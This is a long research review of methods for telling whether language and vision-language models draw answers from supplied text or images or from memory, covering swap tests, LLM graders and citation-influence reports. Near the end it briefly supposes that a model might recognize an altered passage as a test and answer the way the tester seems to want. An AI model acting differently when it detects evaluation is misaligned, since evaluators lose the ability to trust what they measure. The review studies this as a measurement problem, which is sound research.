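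The documents came from the internet, so they may also be in the models' training text. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful because the requests are new, and because models should avoid drawing on what they learned in training. But the score penalizes a remembered claim only if it is missing from the document, so it can't show whether a model remembered a claim that the document also contains. The benchmark doesn't test models without the document or with an altered one, though either test would help show whether a claim came from the document or from training.

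How much this matters depends on the request. One prompt asks which famous economists a document mentions, and a model could hardly answer that reliably without reading the document. Another asks for money-saving tips from a document of advice for college students. A model could write many of the same tips from general knowledge, and the judges would accept them.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with the same prompts and basic scoring method but newer judges. The new version should measure support more accurately, but it can't separate context use from memory any better. Another benchmark in the same collection, which tests web search, accounts for memory by leaving out questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching.

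### Training models to name what influenced them

A more direct approach is to train a model to report whether the supplied information affected its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this by comparing a model's answers with and without the information. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. Give the model a question together with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. Ask it to end its reply with a line naming any information that its answer depends on, or "none".
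2. Ask the question four more times without the information. Call the information *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. Call it *non-influential* if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. Drop the remaining cases.
3. Correct the last line of the original reply to match this label, and leave the rest unchanged.
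4. Train the model on the corrected replies.

They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, with user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI as the training contexts. They scored each model by averaging how often it named information that influenced its answer and how often it left out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. On 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, the models scored 0.49 to 0.80 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards.

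On a larger set of 1,708 questions, the trained models scored about 0.8, while eleven commercial models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% of the suggestions that had influenced its answers. GPT-5.5 named 55%, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The improvement partly carried over to passages the researchers had not written, taken from FaithEval, that argue for false answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 98% of cases where it was influential and 65% of cases where it was not. After training, it did so in 86% to 92% and 21% to 38% of those cases, respectively, depending on the training run.

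The models also learned to do more than name whatever agreed with their answers. When the user's suggestion was correct, a rule that always named whatever agreed with the answer scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while the trained models scored 0.72 to 0.83.

However, the definition of "influential" excludes overdetermined answers, where context and memory agree. If a model would give the same answer without a document, the document counts as non-influential, even if the model copied the answer from it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer, and that the model may still have used the information internally.

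The training can therefore teach a model to give a misleading report. The instructions tell the model to write "none" if it answered from its own knowledge alone, but the label shows only that it would usually have given the same answer anyway. In one case, the model didn't recognize a phrase in the question, explicitly went with the search result, and named that result in its last line. Zhou and colleagues counted this as an error because the model had given the same answer in three of four attempts without the search result. Yet the model may have accurately reported how it reached the answer in that case.

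### What a reader wants from a citation

A reader who only wants to verify a claim needs a document that supports it, and it doesn't matter whether the model found that document before or after it answered.

Other readers want to know whether the model would have reached the same answer without the document. CREDIT addresses this question, which can matter a great deal when a user suggests an answer. The model's agreement adds no evidence if it comes only from the suggestion, but it may add some if the model would have given that answer anyway. Even then, the model's memory may not be independent of a document it is given, since that document could have been in its training text.

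A reader may also want to know whether the model used the document it cites, such as whether a legal assistant consulted the contract. Neither a support score nor CREDIT can show this when the document agrees with the model's memory. A support score counts the citation as correct whether or not the model used the contract, and CREDIT trains the model to write "none" in both cases.

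## Do graders read the reference answer, and do image models look at the image?

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade other models' answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and should accept the answer if it agrees with the reference. But when the question is about the capital of France, a grader that learned the capital in training can accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon" without reading the reference. Accurate grading against true, familiar references therefore can't show that the grader read them. Images raise the same problem, since a model can correctly call the banana in a photograph yellow without looking at the photograph.

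### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a swap test on thirteen graders: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. They used about 3,450 questions from four existing sets, and the test had three steps:

1. Replace the reference answer with a wrong one. A *random swap* takes another answer of the same type from the same question set, while a *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. In one random swap, the number of University of California campuses changes from 10 to 126.
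2. Have GPT-4o write one sentence that gives the original answer and one that gives the substitute.
3. Have each grader mark both sentences against the original reference, then against the substitute.

When the reference is 126, the grader should accept the sentence with 126 and reject the one with 10, because its task is to compare answers with the reference.

With the original references, GPT-4o marked 98.5% of the answers correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions, and GPT-5 marked 97.6% correctly. After a random swap, GPT-4o fell to 49.8% and GPT-5 only to 95.3%. Across the four question sets, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 points, and plausible swaps lowered it by 8 to 22. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points, a difference between the models that did not show up with the original references.

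The separate results for the two sentences show that GPT-4o was not guessing, even though its 49.8% looks like it. The table shows, for some of the graders, the share of SciQ answers they accepted after a random swap. The first two rows are imaginary graders that rely on only one source.

| Grader | Accepted the substitute, which matches the reference | Accepted the original answer, which contradicts it |
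|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 100% | 0% |
| Memory only | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. If it had ignored the reference, it would have kept accepting the original answers. It seems to have accepted an answer mainly when the reference and its memory both supported it, while the small Qwen model often accepted an answer that either source supported. GPT-4o evidently read the reference, contrary to Lee and colleagues' conclusion that graders disregard it, but it often didn't accept an answer that only the reference supported.

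In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer had been replaced with the actor Bing Russell. The grader wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected an answer that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues found that the grader overrode the reference in the same way in all 50 explanations they read, but they had picked cases in which asking for an explanation turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

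### When graders override the reference

Graders lost more accuracy when the substitute answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A grader can be confident that Elizabeth II was not a goalkeeper, but an unfamiliar name might belong to a footballer missing from its memory. Graders also lost more accuracy on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have firmly in memory.

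Lee and colleagues added a control to check that the accuracy gap came from the conflict with the grader's memory rather than from the swap itself. They had each grader answer the questions first, and where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared, so the graders could apply a swapped reference when it matched their own answers.

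This control supports the explanation less than it first appears to. The original reference contradicts the grader's answer here, so if every contradiction lowered accuracy, the graders should have done worse with the original references than with the new ones. They did about equally well with both. The graders may not have been confident in their own answers to these questions, and some of the competing answers were close. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism". The results best fit the explanation that graders override a reference mainly when they are confident it is wrong.

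Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss caused by random swaps on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason before its verdict reduced the loss caused by plausible swaps on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but raised the loss caused by random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2.

A benchmark with true, familiar answers can produce accurate scores whether its grader relies on the reference answers or on its own memory. The scores become unreliable when the references contradict the grader's memory, either because a fact has changed since its training or because the benchmark uses false facts on purpose, as swap tests do. If a model always gave the substitute answer in a test with random swaps on Natural Questions, and GPT-4o graded it against the substitutes, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o would accept only about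 27% of its answers. The model would then wrongly appear to ignore most of its passages.

A grader that relies only on the reference makes other mistakes, because references are often incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a check of 624 answers in which such graders wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A grader could correct some of those rejections with its own knowledge, so whether it should use that knowledge depends on how much the benchmark's makers trust their references.

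### Asking about an image without showing it

A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text. Researchers can test how well it answers questions about images from the text alone by leaving out the images, just as they leave out the passage in a reading test. The resulting score is called a text-only baseline.

Programs could often answer the questions in early image-question datasets without using the image. In VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A program could reach 87% accuracy on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs and tended to ask about things in them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, trained a program on the questions alone, and it scored 48.2%, compared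 with 60.4% for the winner of that year's VQA competition, which also used the photographs.

Baselines without the images can still be high. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. That ratio includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% on four-option questions with the images, and guesses without them, keeps half its accuracy. But guessing can't explain the results of a text-only model with 3 billion weights that they trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to any X-rays, it beat all the leading models they compared it with on held-out questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

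The wording of a text-only test affects the baseline. Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when the prompt told them that the image was missing and that they should guess. When the question arrived without its image or these instructions, the models often described a nonexistent image and answered from that description. A test that asks for guesses can therefore underestimate how well a model does without images. Models also don't reliably report that an image is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 35.5% of 1,116 science questions correctly with the images and 21.0% without them, but they mentioned that necessary evidence was missing in only 9.2% of their answers without images.

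Researchers can write questions with a low baseline. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts. So it must have needed the visual input for about 47% of the questions.

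As with passages, a high baseline doesn't show that a model ignored the images when it had them.

### Two images for one question

Goyal and colleagues therefore changed the image and kept the question. They showed people 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. As with paired passages, a program that ignores the image must answer at least one of the pair wrong. On the paired photographs, the competition winner's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the question-only program's score fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. When they retrained the winner on the same amount of paired data, its score rose to 56.1%.

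People found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the similar photographs didn't contain the object in question, and sometimes the obvious answer was almost always true. For example, the answer to "What color is the banana?" was rarely anything but yellow, because almost all the bananas in the photographs were yellow. Pairs of ordinary photographs therefore leave out some of the questions that a model can most easily answer from memory.

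When an image is swapped, a model might change its answer just because the image is different, regardless of what the new one shows. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, controlled for this with two swaps. They asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung, then replaced it with another patient's X-ray that had either the same right answer or the opposite one. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

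| Model | Right answer unchanged | Right answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" every time and still scored 59.7% on these questions. Mistral changed its answer about equally often in both cases, so its changes didn't follow the finding. A test with only the reversed X-rays would have suggested that Mistral occasionally used the image. The other three models clearly responded to the finding. They still kept about half of the answers they should have reversed, but this doesn't mean they ignored half the X-rays, because they often misread X-rays in general.

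The same experiment shows why removing an image is less informative than swapping it. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the three models that used the images answered "no" whenever they gave an answer, so they were right only when the correct answer was "no". Their accuracy depended on that default, not on how they had answered with the real X-rays.

### Pictures that contradict memory

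Image generators can now make pictures that contradict familiar facts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of birds with three legs, mammals with five, Adidas-like logos with four stripes, and altered flags and game boards. Vo and colleagues asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture and 2.1% for the animals. In 75.7% of cases they gave the answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from familiar facts or patterns.

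*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) found nearly the opposite with three much smaller models. The researchers changed the colors of some familiar objects, such as making a strawberry blue, and the relative sizes of others. When asked for the color of the object in the picture, Qwen2-VL was right for 83.7% of the recolored objects and 85.2% of the normal ones. The picture affected the models' answers even when the question wasn't about it. When asked what color most objects of that kind are, Qwen2-VL was right 87.1% of the time with a normal picture and 47.5% with a recolored one.

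The two studies used different models, but the type of change probably matters too. A new color covers the whole object, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture and requires the model to count. As with false passages, how often a model follows the context depends on how the researchers altered it.

More recent models still have trouble with altered counts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%. A ranking based on the normal pictures would have put Claude Sonnet 5 above Gemma 4 31B, even though Gemma was better at counting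 what was in the picture.

These models answered without extended reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of the open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They didn't report this comparison for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models in the test.

Altered pictures are hard to make because image generators also tend to produce what is usual. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated pictures with altered counts were usable, compared with 120 of 135 with altered colors. The study also regenerated the normal pictures with the same program, so that the look of generated images couldn't by itself explain a model's lower score on the altered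 ones.

### Poor vision or strong memory?

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog may have answered from memory, or it may have processed the image but failed to detect the fifth leg. A correct count on the normal picture doesn't rule out the second explanation, because that count could also come from memory. Swapped text rarely has this problem, because "Lyon" is as easy to read as "Paris".

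Researchers first check that people can see the change. In *CounterCount*, people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. This rules out unclear pictures but not poor vision in the models. Models also become less accurate as the number of objects grows, even without a conflict, so most counts in *CounterCount* are small.

On the altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were exactly the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that errors caused by poor counting would be spread over different numbers. But a model that overlooks one added leg will also give the usual number, whatever it remembers. By contrast, a model that reports four legs on a dog with only three visible after one is removed can't merely have missed a leg, though it might have mistaken a tail for one. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the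 pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added, which is good evidence that memory contributed.

In another control, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognize but its legs no harder to see. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points. If poor vision were the only problem, we wouldn't expect blurring to improve accuracy, so recognizing the animal must have caused some of the errors. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy much more, from 17.1% to 38.1%, by removing the background, but that may also have made the objects easier to count.

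As a reverse control, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, made the altered part of their pictures easier to see by adding close-ups of it. Without the close-ups, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the normal pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The close-ups helped both models, so limited vision probably explains some of their errors. Several open models gained little or did worse, and kept giving the usual answer. The prompts also stated the usual fact before the question, which may have made the models more likely to repeat it.

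Researchers can also test models on pictures they couldn't have memorized. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks per cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell and asked about it. The models were right only 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Models can therefore do badly on an altered picture even when no familiar fact misleads them, so memory may not explain all the errors on the altered animals and logos.

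Measurements inside a model can show whether the visual information was available. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of the models' image-processing components, and it extracted the leg count with 95.26% accuracy, so the models had encoded the extra leg that they almost never reported. This doesn't prove that memory overrode the image, because a model can encode the right number and still give a wrong one when it has no usual count to fall back on. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested counting alone. A probe recovered the number of objects from Qwen3-VL's activations with an average error below 0.1, but the model's answers quickly became less accurate above four objects. The researchers traced the loss to the last step, where the model turns its internal representation into a written number.

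## What else can make a swap test mislead?

A swap test with a well-made passage can still mislead if researchers misjudge what the model would have answered without the passage, or if they ignore answers that match neither name. A model can also pass the test by copying a name from a passage it hasn't understood.

### Deciding what the model knows

Researchers usually find known items by asking each question once without a passage, but a model can get a question right by luck. Suppose 100 items pass this check, but the model guessed 10 of them. After a swap, it keeps its answer on 36 of the 90 items it knows and gives the substitute on the other 54, a memorization ratio of 0.40. It has no memorized answer for the 10 guessed items, so it gives the substitute on all of them. The ratio for the whole set is then 36/100, or 0.36. If a share *g* of the items are guesses, and the model always gives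 the substitute on them, the measured ratio is (1 − *g*) times the true one.

A model may not always drop a real guess when a passage contradicts it, but models seem to give up weak knowledge more easily. *When to Trust Context* (2025) describes a test that used increasingly wrong passages. The model soon rejected them on the items it knew best, but on items it knew weakly or not at all, it still followed more than 70% of even the most extreme ones.

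The error can be larger when researchers use a list of items that a different model knows. *CUB*, a benchmark of context use, built one of its three datasets from facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorized, then checked that each of the benchmark's models had memorized at least 70% of them. A model at that minimum would not know 30% of the items, so a true ratio of 0.40 could come out as 0.28. In *Memory vs. Context?*, some small models almost never gave a book's real author when given a sentence that named a false one. They couldn't name any of the real authors without the sentence either, so their low ratios were not evidence of careful reading.

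A single question can also miss something the model knows. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions without any passage. They then repeated the questions the models got wrong, using ten rewordings and different instructions and sampling settings. The models got 62% of these questions right at least once, or 64% when one of the instructions also allowed "I don't know".

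But one right answer in many attempts is a lenient standard. Among the questions that a model sometimes got right, Gemma answered the typical one correctly for only about 17% of 30 rewordings, and Llama for about 13%. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, and trying more rewordings can only increase the number of lucky guesses.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, used a stricter rule. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as known only if the right answer was the most frequent. The models almost always answered correctly for known facts and almost never for unknown ones. But all ten answers were to the same wording of the question, so we can't tell from them whether another wording would have changed the result. Ten different wordings are more informative than ten repetitions, and Kim and colleagues found that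 about ten wordings were enough for their labels to agree closely with those based on all 30.

Sun and colleagues instead showed the model two candidate answers and asked in separate yes/no questions whether each was correct. They kept an item only if the model accepted exactly one answer. This makes it harder to pass by always saying yes, but a model may recognize an answer it couldn't have produced on its own.

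Consistent answers don't prove that a model has memorized a fact, either. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorized her birthplace, or just because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to the small model GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them. Another 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the facts. Some of the models' predictions about invented people also stayed the same across several wordings, although the models could not have memorized anything about them.

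An answer inferred from a name still comes from training, so it competes with the passage as a memorized fact does. But the model may be more likely to answer from the passage when its alternative is an inference rather than a memorized fact, which would lower the ratio.

A strict rule for which items count as known creates the opposite bias. It selects the facts the model has learned most firmly, where it is most likely to keep its original answer despite the passage. Two researchers could therefore get different ratios from the same model and passages if one required a single right answer and the other required nine out of ten.

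### Small changes to the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* tests 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. It compares an ordinary question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-14B, this change alone altered the share of answers given from memory by 95 percentage points.

They also placed a short text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia 2.8B then adopted the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same text often lowered adoption, by as much as 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral models. The plant text had nothing to do with capitals, so it changed neither the models' knowledge nor the evidence for the false answer. A ratio from one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model behaves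 with another.

The kind of fact matters too. The share of remembered answers, averaged over all the models, was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders. This gap is partly because the models knew far more of the languages than the founders.

### Answers that match neither name

The memorization ratio counts only original and substitute answers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the other answers from each of several kinds of swap to see what the ratio misses. The table shows three of these 40-answer samples.

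| What the model answered | Swap with same type of name | Swap with different type | Another name for the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of the original answer | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| A version of the substitute | 5 | 3 | – |
| Another correct answer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated words from the passage | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Something invented | 19 | 26 | 6 |
| Anything else | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The first two rows are mostly scoring errors. The scoring program required an exact match, so it rejected "the astros" when the original answer was "the Houston Astros". The third row contains answers that the researchers hadn't anticipated. In one altered passage, a woman called Abby graduated from Canberra and took a master's degree at Georgia State. The model answered "Georgia State" when asked where she went to college, which shows that it had used the passage, but the program accepted only "Canberra".

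In the earlier experiment with a memorization ratio of 27%, 36% of the answers matched neither name. If those answers divided up like the 40 in the first column, correcting the scoring errors would raise the ratio only to 28%. But the share of all answers taken from the passage would rise from 47% to about 62%, because it would include answers like Georgia State and the unrelated words. These figures are rough because they rely on a sample of 40.

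Even the invented answers show that the passage had an effect. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird". It had correctly answered "The Crazy Chicken" with the original passage, so the edit must have changed its answer, unless its answers vary by chance. The ratio ignores such cases. Invented answers may also have causes other than conflict, since the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time when the new name meant the same as the old one.

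Lai and Huang, as well as Luo and colleagues, found that current models also decline to answer or object to the passage. A program that only searches for names can't score these replies reliably. For example, "The passage gives Lyon, but the capital is Paris" contains both answers.

### Measuring how far the probabilities move

To detect effects that leave the printed answer unchanged, Du and colleagues, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. For a given question, the *persuasion score* of a passage *c* is:

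ψ(*c*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a* | *c*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a* | *c*) is the probability of answer *a* with that passage, and *p*(*a*) is its average probability over all the passages in the test. A score of zero means that the passage leaves the model's probabilities at their average values. The *susceptibility score* of the question is the average persuasion score, weighted by how likely each passage is:

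χ = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*)

Suppose a test has two equally likely passages about the capital of France, one naming Paris and the other Lyon, and that a model gives no other answer. Three imaginary models might behave as follows:

| Model | Probability of "Paris" with the Paris passage | Probability of "Paris" with the Lyon passage | Most probable answers | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
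| Stubborn | 0.99 | 0.98 | Paris, Paris | 0.001 |
| Wavering | 0.99 | 0.60 | Paris, Paris | 0.14 |
| Compliant | 0.99 | 0.01 | Paris, Lyon | 0.64 |

For the wavering model, the average probability is 0.795 for "Paris" and 0.205 for "Lyon". Using natural logarithms, the persuasion score of the Lyon passage is 0.60 × log(0.60/0.795) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.205), or about 0.10. The Paris passage scores about 0.19, and their average is 0.14. If the stubborn and wavering models always give their most probable answers, both have a memorization ratio of 1, although the Lyon passage affected the wavering model far more.

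Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of fact, using 600 short contexts for each. They compared susceptibility with the memorization ratio in one model, Pythia 6.9B. Susceptibility was generally low when the ratio was high, but could be high or low when the ratio was low. They suggest that this variation depends on how confident the model was initially, since an answer it had little confidence in can change without much change in the probabilities.

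The scores measure any change in the model's output, so a passage that made the model decline to answer could score as high as one that convinced it. The passages that the model followed had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others for 59% of the kinds of fact when questions called for a name or similar answer, but for only 34% when they were yes/no questions. The researchers used only the probabilities of the next token, so they couldn't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. Each passage is compared with the average, so adding or removing other passages can change its score.

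Using a related score, Augenstein reports that altered passages persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change often. The graders that Lee and colleagues tested seemed to hold more strongly to unchanging facts, but the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle which kind of fact is easier to override.

### Copying a name without understanding

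A model that answers "Lyon" after a swap has used the passage, but it may only have copied a city name from it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give an example that seems to require more: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

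They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes/no questions about causes that require a similar combination. Each prompt states an assumption, and the model has to decide whether one event would cause another:

- When the assumption agreed with common knowledge, such as rain causing floods, the models were right at least 90% of the time.
- When it added something new, they were right 60% to 75% of the time. In one example, rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question is whether rain improves his health.
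- When it contradicted common knowledge, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One example assumes that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether it helps cacti grow.
- When it was irrelevant, they did well again, and GPT-5 was almost always right.

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but helped only slightly with contradictions. Some of the errors may come from the questions, because a sensible reader could accept that heavy rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti.

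In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts until they could combine two facts they had learned. They then trained the models further on three kinds of question, in equal numbers. Translated into ordinary language, these were:

| Question | Right answer | Does copying the place in the assumption work? |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Yes |
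| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | No |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | No |

The models soon learned to repeat the place in the assumption, and so scored highly on questions of the first kind, including the one that had seemed to require reasoning. They never did well on the third kind, where they should have ignored the assumption. When the researchers included such questions in the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. A swap test in which "Italy" counts as proof of reasoning therefore needs at least one of the other questions as a control.

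Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in practical tasks. They gave models the facts they were missing, such as the current way to call a function in a software library, and asked them to write a program. OpenAI's o4-mini included all the necessary facts in its reasoning in 77.0% of the tasks, but it both did this and wrote a working program in only 40.6%. A correct answer can also hide a mistake. A model asked where the prime minister's spouse was born can name the wrong prime minister and still answer correctly if both prime ministers' spouses were born in the same place.

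### From single names to real documents

Results for known facts and single names may not hold for other material. *CUB* compares three kinds of text: one-sentence statements from CounterFact, Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, and real web evidence about disputed claims. In the first two rows for each model below, the conflicting text contains a substitute name. The score is the share of answers that match the text if the text is relevant, or that match the model's answer without any text if it is irrelevant.

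| Model and text | Text with the right answer | Conflicting text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, one sentence | 99.4% | 4.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Wikipedia | 81.4% | 59.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, web evidence | 97.9% | 43.2% | 76.5% |
| Command A, one sentence | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Command A, Wikipedia | 79.2% | 62.7% | 28.9% |
| Command A, web evidence | 95.9% | 57.3% | 76.5% |

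The instruction-tuned Qwen model and Cohere's Command A look the same when given correct single sentences. When the sentence was false, Qwen almost never followed it, while Command A always did. But Command A also abandoned its own answer nearly every time the sentence was irrelevant, so its perfect score may reflect indiscriminate copying. The two models followed conflicting text about equally often when it came in Wikipedia passages, so testing them only on single sentences would have greatly overstated the difference between them.

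Even that difference depended on the prompt. The original prompt for the single sentences contained no instructions, and a better one raised Qwen's score on conflicting sentences from 4.9% to 95.3%. The test is also narrow, since 80% of these items are about capitals.

Labels for irrelevant text can be wrong too. For 244 of the Wikipedia passages labeled irrelevant (14%), at least five of the nine models switched to the right answer after reading the passage. Some of these passages probably contained useful evidence. Others were only a heading that happened to name the answer, such as "Scythe" for a question about the Grim Reaper's weapon.

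When researchers asked models to judge whether a text was relevant, the models sometimes called a false sentence irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned, so they had evidently read it. A more capable model might recognize an obviously altered passage as a test. It could then repeat the false name because the tester seems to want it, or reject the name as a likely trap. Neither response would show how the model treats an honest mistake in an ordinary document.

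The texts in *CUB* are at most a paragraph long and all in English. Longer prompts can change the results. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B gave a right answer with fully supported reasoning in 83.6% of cases when the prompt held only the missing facts for one question. When the prompt also held the missing facts for 499 other questions, this fell to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Swap tests are also harder to apply to a contract or an argument, because the conclusion may depend on several clauses or steps, and there may be no single name to replace.

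### Reporting every answer

Researchers can avoid many of these errors by testing each item under four conditions and publishing all the answers. The figures below are invented and show one model's results on 100 questions. The first four columns of numbers add up to 100, and the last column is the number of replies that also mention a conflict.

| Condition | Original answer | Substitute | Another answer | Declines | Mentions a conflict |
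|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 80 | 1 | 7 | 12 | – |
| Original passage | 95 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered passage | 32 | 48 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Irrelevant passage | 52 | 1 | 7 | 40 | 0 |

The memorization ratio is 32/80, or 0.40. After the swap, 20 answers matched neither name, and the model objected to 15 of the altered passages. The first row of the table confirms that the model would hardly ever have given the substitute names without reading them. The last row shows that it often declines to answer when a passage doesn't help, although it could have answered many of those questions from memory.

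Totals don't show on which of the 80 known items the model changed its answer, so the published data should link the four answers to each question. Readers could then apply a stricter rule for known items and recalculate the ratio. Zhang and colleagues already link answers this way in their paired test.

Researchers should also state how they decided which facts the model had learned, and repeat the test with several wordings. If the ratio is 0.40 with one wording and 0.75 with another, they should report both, because the average would not match the result for either wording.

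## Can context use be detected when context and memory agree?

We can't tell from the final answer alone whether a model used a passage that agrees with its memory. Researchers have looked for other signs in the wording of answers and in the model's activations, and some of these show that an agreeing passage affects the model. But nobody has yet shown that any of these signs can tell us whether the model took its answer from the passage or remembered it while the passage was there.

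### What a swap test leaves open

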